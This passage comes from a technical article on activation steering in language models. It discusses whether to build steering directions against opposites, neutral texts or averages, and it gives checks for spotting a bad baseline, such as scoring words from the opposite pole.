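That is weaker evidence against opposites than it seems. The positive features still came from subtracting the undesired examples, so they still depended on the opposite. The undesired examples also mixed opposites with neutral texts. For love, they included both "Hate" and "I don't care", and for conspiracy theories, they included fact-checking, phone batteries and the weather. This mixture probably explains some of the variety among the negative features. The detailed comparison covered only anger and praise, with ten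 samples per setting.

Using varied opposites can help when the baseline is a plain average. In the *kind*–*cruel* example, one opposite with its own property puts the direction 45 degrees off. Averaging several opposites with unrelated properties, such as violence, greed, coldness and deceit, shrinks the error, as averaging several pairs does. Picking out the largest negative features has the opposite effect, because it keeps the individual properties that averaging would have reduced.

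Distance from the concept is a poor guide to choosing a baseline. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked.

### Which baseline to use

An opposite is the natural choice when the concept is a scale and the aim is to tell its two ends apart. The two words should differ in little else, and several opposites are safer than one. A neutral baseline makes sense when the opposite has strong qualities of its own, or when the question is whether a property is present at all. The neutral texts then need the same form as the texts that express the concept, or the direction will measure the difference in form. An average suits nouns, topics and genres, which have no opposite. If the goal is to separate a word from a particular neighbour, that neighbour is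 the right baseline. Wang and colleagues, for example, use AutoLexSteer to steer from *treasury* to *bank*.

Software leaves this choice to the user. *EasySteer*, for instance, accepts negative examples that are either opposite to the concept or independent of it, and subtracts both kinds in the same way.

An easy way to detect a bad neutral baseline is to score words from the opposite pole. On a good direction for positivity, *awful* should score clearly below ordinary words. In the example at the start, it scored the same as ordinary words. If it scores above them, the direction mostly measures something both poles share.

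This test can't expose a bad opposite, because the opposite's own words score low whether or not the opposite is a good one. Finding a bad opposite requires test words that have its suspected side property but not the concept. For example, if *battle* and *surgery* score as unkind, the direction is partly about violence. For an average, the simplest test is to rebuild the direction with another broad collection of words or texts as the baseline. If the cosine between the two versions is well below 1, the direction depends on which words or texts were in the average.
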